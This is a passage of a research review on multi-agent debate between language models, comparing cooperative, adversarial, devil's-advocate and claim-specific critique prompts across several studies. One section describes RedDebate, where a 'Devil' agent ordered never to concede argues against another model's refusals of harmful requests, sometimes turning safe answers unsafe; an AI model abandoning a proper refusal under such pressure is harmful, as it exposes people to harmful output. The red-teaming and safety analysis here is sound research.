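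| Model | Alone | Cooperative debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

Li and colleagues argue that adversarial debate introduces "divergent noise", meaning conflicting arguments that derail the reasoning. They didn't run an experiment to isolate this effect, and their protocols differ in more than wording. The adversarial and cooperative debates use different numbers of agents and rounds. Only the adversarial debates have a judge, and only the cooperative debates have every agent answer before seeing another's answer. Any of these differences could affect accuracy. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) reports that what agents can see and when they speak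 affect how much they interact and how readily they converge, even with identical prompts.

The results for individual datasets also don't fit the idea that opposition simply adds noise. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.0% alone and InternLM3-8B scored 74.4%. In adversarial debate, Qwen fell to 40.6% while InternLM rose to 76.4%. Yet Qwen lost only one point on MMLU, where it had scored 71.8% alone. If opposition generally added noise, two models with nearly the same starting accuracy should lose about the same amount, and so should one model on two tasks where its starting accuracy is similar. Qwen's drop on MATH may have a narrower cause, such as difficulty acting as judge or extracting a final answer.

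Smit and colleagues provide better evidence that the wording itself matters, because they kept the adversarial protocol and changed only the requested level of agreement. This change turned the worst method on MedQA into the best. The instruction to disagree probably also accounts for some of the deficit in the newer benchmark, especially on medical questions, but we can't tell how much.

Besides disagreeing too much, agents can reinforce one another's wrong assumptions. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65% of the failures to this problem. Adversarial debate is supposed to prevent it, yet scored worse. An agent that shares its peer's misconception can object as instructed and still miss the actual mistake.

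### Whether there is a best level

The best level of disagreement differed across these studies. A moderate amount worked best for ambiguous translations, 90% agreement worked for medical questions, and strong disagreement worked for trick arithmetic. The studies' scales also aren't comparable, since a "troublemaker" may agree with its peers most of the time. But much of the variation makes sense if the best level depends on how often the peers are right.

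A formula from Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Free-MAD*, helps to show why. They model the chance that an agent gives answer r after reading its peers' answers as

P(r) = P_alone(r) × exp(β × S(r)) / Z.

Here P_alone is the chance that the agent would give that answer without peer influence, S measures how closely the answer matches what the peers said, and Z makes the chances add up to one. The instruction sets β, which is the same whether the peers are right or wrong. A positive β makes the agent conform, zero leaves it independent, and a negative β pushes it away from its peers' answer.

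Suppose a question has two possible answers and an agent answering alone would be right 60% of the time. Let S be 1 for the peers' answer and 0 for the other. If β is 1, the agent is right 80% of the time when its peers are right and 36% of the time when they are wrong. If β is −1, those figures swap. When the peers are right on 60% of questions, the conforming agent (β = 1) scores 62% overall and the opposing agent (β = −1) scores 54%. When the peers are right on only 40%, the two scores swap, although neither agent has become better at judging answers.

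In Cui and colleagues' formula, only a β of zero returns an agent to its independent answer. A negative β produces what Willis and Hollander called anticonformity, although Cui and colleagues describe it as pushing the agent back towards its independent answer. Their actual prompt is more careful, and includes a warning that some peers may be adversarial and an instruction to change an answer only if there is a clear sign that it is wrong. They caution that on simple tasks this can still make agents stubborn and less accurate, so they recommend choosing a conforming or anticonforming mode to suit the task.

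Choosing a good setting requires knowing roughly how often the agents will be right, which a designer can measure on a benchmark but may not know for new questions. A setting tuned for one model may also fail for another. The 90% setting that Smit and colleagues chose using GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4 on MedQA, but not for Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model.

A general instruction to disagree produces more false challenges among stronger models, but those models may also be better at rejecting them. In Li and colleagues' results, adversarial debate lowered accuracy by about 13 points for the two weakest text models and by less than 2 for Qwen2.5-14B. The loss didn't shrink steadily with model strength, since GPT-4o mini had the highest accuracy alone and lost 6 points.

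Adversarial debate helped the weakest model in the benchmark, LLaVA-Next-7B, which answers questions about images. Its average score rose from 19.0% alone to 21.4%. Its largest gain was on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it rose from 40.2% to 50.8%. Alone, it had answered most of the MME questions wrong, so even blind disagreement could have helped. Cooperative debate still did slightly better on average, at 22.0%.

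Choosing better agents may matter more than adjusting how much they disagree. In Wu and colleagues' study of debates about logic puzzles, the strongest predictors of success were the agents' accuracy before the debate and the number of agents.

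## Agents ordered to take the opposing side

An agent given a general instruction to disagree can still choose which claims to dispute. Some designers remove that choice by ordering one agent to oppose another before it has read anything, as Liang and colleagues did with their negative agent. Such an agent's objections are reflexive by design, so any defence of the practice has to rest on how they help the other participants, rather than on the agent's judgment about when to object.

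### The argument for an assigned opponent

The argument for ordering an agent to take the opposing side assumes that groups settle on an answer too early, that a critic with a side to defend searches harder for faults than a neutral reader does, and that listeners reject bad objections, so the critic's false ones do little harm.

There is good evidence that language models often give up correct answers to match their peers, and that people in groups can agree before they have shared what they know. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision with four options. No member had enough information to identify the best option, so a group could find it only by pooling what its members knew. A group that agrees at once has little reason to do that. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a related study in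 which teams made better decisions when their members started with different preferences, but the members really held those preferences and had not been assigned them.

The premise about partisan critics draws on a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's thesis on debate between models, summarises the theory and builds on it. Mercier and Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them, and that people are therefore lazy when they produce arguments and demanding when they evaluate someone else's. On this view, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) is useful in a group, because each person makes the case for one view and the others test it. Pecher cites the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that about 90% of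 people fail alone. Small groups solve it 70% to 80% of the time if at least one member has the right insight.

That proviso matters because the member with the right insight helps only if the others can recognise a good argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei made a similar assumption in their 2018 debate proposal, conjecturing that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Mercier and Sperber's theory supports assigned opposition less than it first appears to. In it, people argue for what they believe, so a group hears about as many sides as it has real differences of opinion, and anyone who meets a good enough argument can change sides. An assigned opponent may have no different opinion to contribute, and it can't change sides under its orders. A demanding listener also has to tell good arguments from bad ones, accepting the good and rejecting the bad, whereas an order to object mainly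 makes an agent object more readily to both.

### Critics told only to find faults

Pecher tested a mild form of assigned opposition. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, then criticised one another's answers and revised their own over four rounds. Pecher told each critic to write a short critique "pointing out any hallucinations or inaccuracies in facts/reasoning". He deliberately didn't ask whether the critic agreed, because he wanted to bias critics towards reporting errors, real or not, and expected the extra pressure to improve the revised answers. A critic could still report that it had found nothing wrong, but the prompt didn't mention this option.

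The group's scores rose over the four rounds. They didn't rise when the critics supplied irrelevant text, or when each model revised its own answers alone, so the models seem to have learned something from real criticism. But groups of four copies of one model didn't improve at any of the three model sizes tested, even though their critics had the same fault-finding instruction. So the wording wasn't enough by itself, and the critics probably had to know different things. Pecher didn't test a neutral prompt, so it is unknown whether the fault-finding wording helped at all.

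Pecher read the critiques for ten randomly chosen questions to see whether the models could tell good criticism from bad. Each of the four agents had three critics in each of four rounds, making 480 critiques in total. Pecher counted a critique as valid if it directly supported the correct answer, then checked whether the agent that received it gave the right answer in that round. The first two columns below are shares of all critiques, and the last is calculated from those two.

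| | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong | Right answers within the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid critique | 51.3% | 6.0% | 90% |
| Invalid critique | 22.5% | 20.2% | 53% |

About 43% of the critiques were invalid, and agents gave the right answer much less often after those than after valid ones. This could be because agents weighed each critique on its merits, or because some questions were easier than others. On an easy question, the critics and the agent they criticise all tend to get the answer right, so valid critiques and right answers occur together even if the critiques have no effect. Separating these explanations would require each agent's answer before the critique, which the table omits. The table also doesn't count false challenges, because Pecher's rule classed a critique as valid if it attacked the details of a right answer but supported the answer itself.

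On the same ten questions, the three smaller models gave a combined 21 more right answers over the four rounds than when revising alone. Mistral Large, by far the largest model, gave seven fewer out of 40. That amounts to only about two questions, so it could be chance. Pecher attributes the drop to the strongest model in a group having no better critic to learn from. But the model would have lost nothing if it had rejected every bad objection.

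In a later test with eight fixed critics, a weaker model also improved most. Gemma 3 4B rose from 50.7% to 78.3% after three rounds of criticism, while the 27B version, which started at 72.3%, reached only 74.0%. Several of the critics were much larger than the 4B model, so it may have improved simply because their criticism contained the right answers.

In one transcript, a model was asked what happens if you swallow gum and correctly chose the option that the body excretes it. After four rounds of criticism, it gave the same answer with added warnings about blockages, children who eat non-food items and the resins in historical gums. Pecher thinks the pressure strengthened the answer, but critics who have to find fault will produce such additions whether or not the answer needs them. When the question was "Are you a human?", Qwen3 Coder on a few occasions gradually convinced the whole group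 that Mistral Large was another Qwen3 Coder, even though the other models could see Mistral Large clearly identified in the debate log.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Psychologists have compared assigned opposition with genuine opposition in groups of people. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two such experiments. In the first, which began in 1998, participants in groups of four decided how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, and the researchers scripted every message a participant received.

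Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two of the others did too. In two conditions, the remaining person argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was the person's own opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Both groups were given the same arguments. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their initial position.

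The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it matters what the devil's advocate believes. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same prepared comments in every condition. In one condition, the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the other three, she was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to match it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. The sincere dissenter led them to propose more solutions and more creative ones, but none of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference.

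The most informative case is the devil's advocate who believed what she argued. Listeners heard the same arguments as in the sincere condition and knew just as well that she meant them, but the benefit disappeared when they also knew that someone had asked her to argue. So the listeners weren't simply ignoring arguments they thought insincere. The account in Spirituality & Health suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change position.

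These experiments counted thoughts and ideas but didn't measure whether anyone reached a correct answer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, came closer to measuring judgment by testing how far groups sought information that favoured the option they already preferred. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups began with a real difference of preference, and some used a devil's advocate. Real differences reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

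A team with no sincere dissenter might still benefit from an assigned one, even if the assigned one does less. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. However, a live advocate may argue less well than a scripted one. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, summarise research in which people struggled to argue for positions they didn't hold and produced superficial objections. Their colleagues could also come to dislike them for it.

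A language model can take over the unpopular job of devil's advocate. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) added a devil's advocate based on GPT-4o to online discussions in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member. The model posted a counterargument about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 without the model to 5.89 with it. Participants' sense that they could speak safely didn't change significantly. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the decisions themselves improved.

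It is unclear how much of the human evidence applies to debates between models. The participants in Nemeth's experiments knew who the devil's advocate was, whereas a designer can keep an agent's orders private. That may stop the other agents from dismissing the role, but they should know about the orders. When an agent is told to object, as Liang and colleagues' negative agent was, the mere fact that it objects is not evidence against the claim. Agents that don't know about the orders may still take the objection as a sign that a peer has found a problem.

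### A prompt that forbids concession

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether debate makes models less likely to comply with harmful requests, includes a typical devil's-advocate prompt. The prompt orders an agent called the Devil to reject another agent's responses "regardless of their accuracy or validity" and to point out flaws even if they are minor or speculative. If the other agent improves its answer, the Devil should keep opposing it on new grounds. The guidelines also include the instruction "Do not concede to their viewpoints at any stage".

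This instruction comes close to defining reflexive disagreement. The prompt also requires logic and sound reasoning, but an obedient agent can supply these only when there is a good argument against the claim. Otherwise it has to make a weak argument look strong, which the prompt also encourages by requiring rebuttals that sound "difficult to dismiss".

A second agent, the Angel, always supported the debating agent's response while the Devil attacked it. Asad and colleagues compared this setup with a debate among three equal peers, and with one in which a Socratic agent asked the peers for evidence and questioned their assumptions. Each debate lasted three rounds. One set of debates used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 mini, and another used Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of responses that a safety classifier judged unsafe.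 The harmful requests are direct in HarmBench and hidden in dialogues in CoSafe.

| | HarmBench, first trio | HarmBench, second trio | CoSafe, first trio | CoSafe, second trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Revising alone | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Debate among peers | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Devil and Angel | 24.9% | 36.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
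| Socratic questions | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |

Adding the Devil and Angel helped the first trio and slightly hurt the second, compared with ordinary debate among peers. Socratic questioning did best in all four columns. That comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o mini played the Socratic agent while the small debaters took turns as Devil and Angel. However, Asad and colleagues report that a weaker questioner still improved safety. The Devil never appeared without the Angel, so the study can't isolate the Devil's effect.

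The overall rates combine changes in both directions. On HarmBench, the first trio corrected unsafe responses somewhat more often with the Devil and Angel than in debate among peers. But the Devil and Angel also turned more safe responses into unsafe ones than either of the other kinds of debate. This makes sense if the challenge doesn't depend on what the response says, because an agent that has properly refused a harmful request then faces an opponent arguing that it was wrong to refuse.

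Asad and colleagues treat these reversals partly as a benefit, since they expose weaknesses that a single question would miss. Opposing an answer whether or not it is correct is more useful for finding these weaknesses than for improving answers, because testing whether an agent will hold a correct position under pressure requires an opponent that attacks correct positions.

### A hostile tone and an assigned side

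Qian's September 2026 study measured whether instructing agents to be critical or to take the opposing side changed their views. Committees of two or three agents debated each of 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Some committees used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra. Others used three models from the same family (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol), and the rest mixed Terra with two open-weight models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

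Each agent first chose an answer and wrote a paragraph defending it, without seeing the others'. The agents then took turns replying to one another. With each reply, the agent also recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and its current choice and position on the original question. The other agents saw only the reply.

Qian varied the tone of the agent's instructions from turn to turn. The friendly instruction told the agent to look for common ground and concede readily when the other side had a point. The neutral one added nothing to the basic debate prompt. The hostile one told the agent to search for weaknesses, hidden assumptions and counterexamples in every position, including its own, and to agree only when "genuinely convinced after trying hard to refute".

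In a separate experiment, Qian privately ordered some agents to "take the opposing side" to the main conclusion of the message they were answering. This order fixed the agents' conclusion before they had looked for a reason. The hostile wording, by contrast, sets a higher standard for agreement without assigning a side. An agent that tries to refute a claim and fails can still accept it, so if the agent does disagree, it may have a sound reason.

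The table shows what agents reported in two-member committees. Three-member committees gave similar results.

| Committee | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning agreement, hostile | Leaning disagreement, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 71.3% | 12.0% |
| One family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 57.7% | 23.0% |
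| Mixed | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 46.0% | 43.7% |

In committees of both sizes, agents strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. Most of the change was from strong agreement to agreement with reservations, especially among copies of one model. Agents reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies. The neutral results were close to the friendly ones, so the agents were agreeable by default.

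These labels mostly matched what the agents wrote. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from another developer, rated the replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions, and its ratings matched the labels 82% to 92% of the time. But it rated roughly a fifth to a quarter of the "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement, so some of the reservations seem to have been slight.

The debate about university education shows that the hostile wording can lead to criticism that improves an argument without making either agent pretend that its conclusion is wrong. Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the idea that university matters more for boys. Under the hostile instruction, Terra accepted Inkling's conclusion but disputed two of its reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling, under the same instruction, accepted both corrections and kept its answer.

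Agents rarely changed their answers, switching options on 4.1% to 5.2% of turns in two-member committees. Most agents that switched had first said they strongly agreed with a peer's objection. Such strong agreement was uncommon, but when it occurred, agents switched every time in committees of one model or one model family and 55% of the time in mixed committees. Agents that kept disagreeing with the objection switched at most 3.1% of the time.

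### What forced opposition changed

Qian tested forced opposition in the mixed two-member committees. Qian took existing debates, replaced one agent's reply with a new one written under the private order to oppose, and ended each debate after the other agent responded. The agent given the order, called the challenger, couldn't reveal it and had to reject the main conclusion with concrete reasons instead of quibbling over wording. Each column below covers 300 cases.

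| | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger strongly agreed | 52.3% | 0% |
| Challenger leaned towards disagreement | 26.0% | 73.3% |
| Recipient strongly agreed | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Recipient leaned towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Recipient changed its option | 6.4% | 7.7% |

The challengers all reported disagreement, as instructed, and the 26.7% not shown in the table disagreed strongly. But under the hostile instruction, agents in these committees agreed, strongly or with reservations, in 55.7% of their replies.

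The recipients' disagreement rose nearly as sharply, to 76.0%, but much of the rise occurred because the challengers had changed sides. In the original debates, a challenger often agreed with the recipient, which could agree in return without changing its view. Once the challenger opposed it, a recipient that kept its view had to disagree, so the higher rate doesn't mean that recipients had become more critical.

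Few recipients changed their answers. The difference between 6.4% and 7.7% is about four cases in 300, which could easily be chance. The recipients didn't know that anyone had ordered the opposition, so that knowledge can't explain the small effect here, though it might in Nemeth's experiments.

The challenges did weaken one model's support for its own reasoning. Qian showed the two open-weight models their earlier positions and had them rate their agreement from 1 to 7, once after the peer's argument and once after filler, a meaningless sentence repeated to about the same length. Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.76 after the filler, 6.26 after the original reply and 5.54 after forced opposition, so it still mostly agreed with its earlier positions. Inkling's rating fell only from 6.99 to 6.79 under forced opposition.

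These models may have been hard to sway because they had already committed to an answer. When Qwen3.8-27B saw only the question, it gave the option it later chose an average probability of 45.9%. Once its written answer was part of the conversation, the average was 93.0%. For Inkling, the average rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Challenging an agent before it has stated an answer might therefore have more effect, but Qian didn't test this.

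Qian's explanation is that the agents had no new information to give one another, since they all worked from the same prompt and much the same knowledge. In one debate, Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling objected that people would ordinarily take the survey question to be about whether same-sex relationships are acceptable. Terra hadn't considered that reading and switched to "morally acceptable". Qian recommends giving agents different information or tools instead of ordering them to disagree, though the study didn't compare the two.

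The questions have no correct answers, so the results can't show whether an agent that kept its view was stubborn or sensible. On the university question, a challenger ordered to oppose Inkling would have to argue that a degree matters more for boys, and an agent that rejected that argument would have done nothing wrong. Opposition might change more answers on factual questions that agents get wrong or are unsure about.

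Qian also used only one wording for each tone. The hostile instruction tells agents to look for weaknesses, avoid agreeing out of politeness and consider the strongest opposing view, and any of these could have reduced agreement. The forced experiment tested one kind of committee and allowed only one reply, so it does not show whether an agent would give in after longer opposition.

Qian also measured only the agent under attack. When people use debate to supervise AI, the opponent's arguments are meant for a judge, who may learn from them even if neither debater changes position. Qian didn't test whether a judge would have decided better after hearing the arguments the opponent was ordered to make.

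## Agents asked to challenge particular claims

A designer can ask an agent to name a peer's claim that is wrong or unsupported, give evidence or a reason, and agree if it finds no fault, instead of ordering it to oppose the peer's conclusion. The agent can follow this instruction through a whole debate without making a false challenge. When it does challenge a claim, the other agents can check the disputed line or figure without solving the whole problem again.

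An agent asked to challenge particular claims may still raise unfounded objections. Looking for faults may make it object more readily to everything, as the code reviewers seem to have done when they also had to explain or fix the code. It may also pick a claim more or less at random and make up a reason.

Some prompts mix the two kinds of instruction. The collaborative protocol by Chen and colleagues assigns each debater an answer to defend, but the prompt also tells it to look for decisive errors on either side and adopt valid points. The debater has to choose two to four tests, run each one against both positions, and list which side passed. A debater that follows this prompt may have to report that its own side failed, which the Devil in the experiments by Asad and colleagues could not do.

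Theory suggests that the quality of criticism matters more than the amount. *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) builds on Choi and colleagues' account, in which exchanging answers leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. The paper separates the effect of the majority from the effect of each agent's private critique, and argues that better critique can improve the debate. An instruction to challenge particular claims would therefore have to help agents tell good arguments from bad ones, and making them more critical doesn't do that by itself.

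### Conclusions, premises and inferences

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, which may still be true. If a wall looks red, learning that a red light is shining on it undercuts the reason for thinking it is red, but doesn't show that it is another colour. ASPIC+, a formal framework for modelling arguments, also includes attacks on premises, known as undermining.

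Suppose a peer argues that a bakery's new website increased its sales, because the bakery launched the site in May and sales rose 20% in June. The table shows one challenge of each kind.

| Kind of challenge | Target | Example | If the challenge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The conclusion | In a survey, almost no June customers had seen the website | The conclusion is probably false |
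| Undermining | A premise | The accounts show a rise of 2%, not 20% | The conclusion loses its support but may be true |
| Undercutting | The inference | Sales rose just as much last June, before the website existed | The conclusion loses its support but may be true |

Suppose the agents have the bakery's accounts, which show that sales rose 20% both this June and last June. An agent told to disagree might ignore the accounts and reply that the website didn't increase sales, because people choose a bakery by walking past it. An agent told to challenge a particular claim might accept the 20% figure but reply that sales rose as much last June, so the timing doesn't show that the website caused the rise.

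Either agent could have given the other's reply, since an agent told to disagree may find a real fault and an agent told to challenge a claim may miss one. The difference is clearer if last June's sales were flat, because the agent told to challenge a claim can then say it found no fault, while the agent told to disagree still has to object.

If the website did increase sales, denying the conclusion is a false challenge, but the objection to the inference is still correct. A benchmark that scores only final answers can't distinguish these challenges, because both oppose an argument for the right answer. To measure false challenges when agents are asked to challenge particular claims, researchers need to know which premises and reasoning steps are sound, as well as which answers are right.

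Some challenges target the speaker instead of the argument. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, sort users' challenges to language models into six types. A user can dispute a claim's truth, its grounds, or its fit with established knowledge, question the model's competence or its right to give advice, or object to the harm its advice might do. "You're not qualified to advise on this" gives no reason to think the advice is wrong. Even a challenge to the grounds can be empty, as in their example "That's baseless", which doesn't identify the disputed claim or the missing evidence. A useful instruction to challenge claims has to ask the agent to identify both.

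### Adversarial Review

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested a procedure in which a main agent writes code, a reviewer looks for bugs, and a critic criticises the review. The reviewer and critic argue for up to five rounds, during which the main agent can't edit the code. The main agent then revises the code, and the review starts again. The process ends if the reviewer and critic immediately agree that there are no faults. Every agent was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

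In the original version, the critic had to say whether each bug in the review was real and whether the reviewer had missed any. It then gave a verdict of AGREE or DISAGREE, with a one-line summary of any disagreement. This wording was already close to an instruction to challenge particular claims, because it directed the critic to particular bugs and allowed it to agree.

The procedure solved 87% of 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, compared with 77% for an agent working alone and 82% for MARS, in which three reviewers work independently and a fourth agent combines their reports. (The paper's text also gives 85% for MARS, but the results table and the stated five-point gap both support 82%.) The lead over MARS is about five problems, so it could be due to chance.

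Qiu and Gill then tested the reviews themselves on SWE-PRBench, which contains 100 real pull requests, meaning proposed changes to a program. GPT-5.2 compared each agent's comments with those of the human who had reviewed the change. The score, F1, balances precision (the share of the agent's comments that match) with recall (the share of the human's comments that the agent found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

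Suppose an agent makes five comments and two of them match two of the human's three. Its precision is 40%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 0.5.

| Method | F1 on 100 pull requests |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Adversarial Review, two verdicts | 0.457 |
| Adversarial Review, three verdicts | 0.533 |

The original version did worse than a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill describe two cases that show why. In one, the reviewer found a real bug but also raised two or three hedged concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug. A formatting step turned each bug and concern into a separate comment, and GPT-5.2 judged three of the five to be fabricated.

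In the other case, the reviewer approved the change, but the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill confirmed was a real bug. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic then changed its verdict to AGREE, so the review left out the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never see one another's work, caught it.

To fix these problems, Qiu and Gill replaced the two verdicts with three and told the reviewer how to respond to each.

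| Critic's verdict | When to use it | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| AGREE | Every reported bug is real and none is missing | Keep every reported bug unchanged |
| DISAGREE_EVIDENCE | The critic can cite code that contradicts a reported bug | Revise or drop the bug |
| DISAGREE_CONCERN | The critic doubts a reported bug but can't cite code against it | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

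The new prompts also told the critic to use the third verdict to request evidence, not to suppress findings. They told the reviewer not to approve the change just because the critic had called a bug speculative. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of any method on this test.

### How much the new verdicts explain

The gain over the original version is fairly large, but the lead over two independent reviewers is only 0.03. The results table gives no margins of error, and a difference that small could easily be chance with 100 pull requests. Qiu and Gill also revised the prompts after studying failures on the same benchmark they used to measure the improvement, so the new prompts may work better on those pull requests than on others.

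The experiment introduced the evidence requirement, the extra verdict and the reviewer's new rules together, so it can't show which change helped. The rules don't fully address either case study. In the first, the critic agreed with every weak concern. If it did that again, the new rules would make the reviewer keep them all. The revision could help in that case only if the extra verdict encouraged the critic to question more of the concerns.

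In the second case, the critic had found a bug that the reviewer had missed. The new prompt tells the reviewer to add any missed bug to the review, whichever verdict the critic gives. This would have put the real bug in the review, but it would also let in an imaginary one, because the reviewer's rules don't require evidence to add a bug. The critic does need evidence to get a reported bug dropped straight away.

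The second failure was also a case of premature agreement, so part of the improvement may come from making agents less willing to give in rather than from reducing unfounded objections. F1 can't separate these effects. It also measures how closely an agent's comments match a human's, not whether its objections are true, so reporting a real bug that the human missed lowers the agent's score.

A further test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, used the original two verdicts instead of three. Adversarial Review fixed 75.2% of the issues, compared with 71.6% for an agent working alone and 72.6% for MARS, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. One case shows how a specific objection can help even with only two verdicts. Clearing a chart's axis erased the settings that controlled which labels were visible. The other methods tried to restore the settings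 afterwards, and their fixes failed. In Adversarial Review, the critic identified the step that erased the settings, and the main agent changed that step instead.

The study gives stronger evidence for controlling how agents settle an objection than for any one way of asking for objections. It doesn't include a critic with a general instruction to disagree, so it can't show whether asking agents to challenge particular claims works better.

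### Reflect, critique, refine

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, 2025) developed a prompt that asks debating agents to challenge particular claims, and trained a single model on the debate transcripts. They had started with Du and colleagues' cooperative prompt, but agents given that prompt often copied a confident wrong answer or preferred the longer of two explanations.

Their replacement, Reflect-Critique-Refine, has three steps. First, each agent says why its own answer might be wrong. It then criticises exactly two peers' explanations, naming a specific flaw or a step it can't verify. Finally, it may change its answer only if it adds at least one new step of reasoning. The debate ends when all the agents agree. If they still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, they vote.

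The researchers compared this prompt with the original in debates among three agents, using eight models. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.7 points on GSM-Plus (a harder set of mathematics problems), and 0.7 points on a set of difficult science questions. The largest gain, 7.9 points, was on GSM-Plus with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The average sycophancy rate on GSM-Plus fell from 0.28 to 0.13.

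Some of that fall may come from the definition of sycophancy. Srivastava and colleagues count an agent as sycophantic if it switches to a peer's wrong answer without adding new reasoning. The new prompt asks agents to add reasoning whenever they switch, so an agent that copies a wrong answer and adds an unnecessary step of reasoning no longer counts, even though it has still given in. The accuracy gains don't depend on this definition.

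Requiring exactly two critiques could also produce false challenges. Suppose two of three agents have a sound solution and the third has a wrong one. Each agent must criticise both of the others, so four of the six critiques must target a sound solution. An agent can avoid inventing an error by naming a step that it can't verify, but it can't simply say that a solution is right.

The rule about new reasoning has a similar drawback, because agents that follow it strictly could become stubborn. In the conference version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues require a step that no agent has given in any earlier round. An agent convinced by a peer's complete and correct proof would have to invent an unnecessary step before it could accept the answer.

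It isn't clear that the agents received either rule, because the prompts printed in the paper don't mention two critiques or a new step. They instruct the agent to analyse every solution, including its own, and identify any errors. The agent must then defend its answer, correct it, or explain why a peer's answer is right. This instruction is milder and allows agreement without requiring a set number of objections.

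The researchers say that phrases such as "identify any errors" reliably lead models to write words like "mistake", and consider this an advantage. But if the phrases also do this when a solution is sound, they make the agent quicker to object without improving its judgment. The ablation (a test that changes part of a method to see what difference it makes) measures accuracy, sycophancy and length, but not how many of the criticisms were correct. It also changes the whole prompt at once, and the comparison prompt is a cooperative one, not one that orders agents to disagree.

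### Debates with numbered claims

Numbering every claim can make it easier to identify the target of an objection. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) does this in CHAL, a system for questions without an agreed answer. Each agent breaks its position into definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, gives each part a label such as A2 or C1, and lists which parts depend on which. It also gives most parts a strength from 0 to 1.

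Another agent then challenges particular parts of the position. The defender must refute the challenge, concede it or defer. A separate adjudicator scores both sides and decides whether the challenge is valid, the rebuttal is valid, or the matter is unresolved. The defender has to weaken its position if the challenge is valid, and it records an uncertainty if the matter is unresolved.

The strengths show how an objection to a premise affects the rest of an argument. No claim may be stronger than the weakest part it depends on. By default, the strength of the whole position is

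average strength of its claims × n / (n + 1),

where n is the number of claims. Suppose a position has two claims with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. Their average is 0.7, so the position's strength is 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47. If a successful challenge lowers the evidence behind the stronger claim to 0.3, that claim can be no stronger than 0.3 either. The average falls to 0.45 and the position's strength to 0.30. The agent becomes less confident but doesn't have to adopt the opposite view, as it might if the challenge had simply been "you are wrong".

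The formula also rewards agents for making more claims, so an agent can recover some strength without answering the challenge. If the weakened agent adds a third claim with a strength of 0.45, its average stays the same but its position rises to about 0.34.

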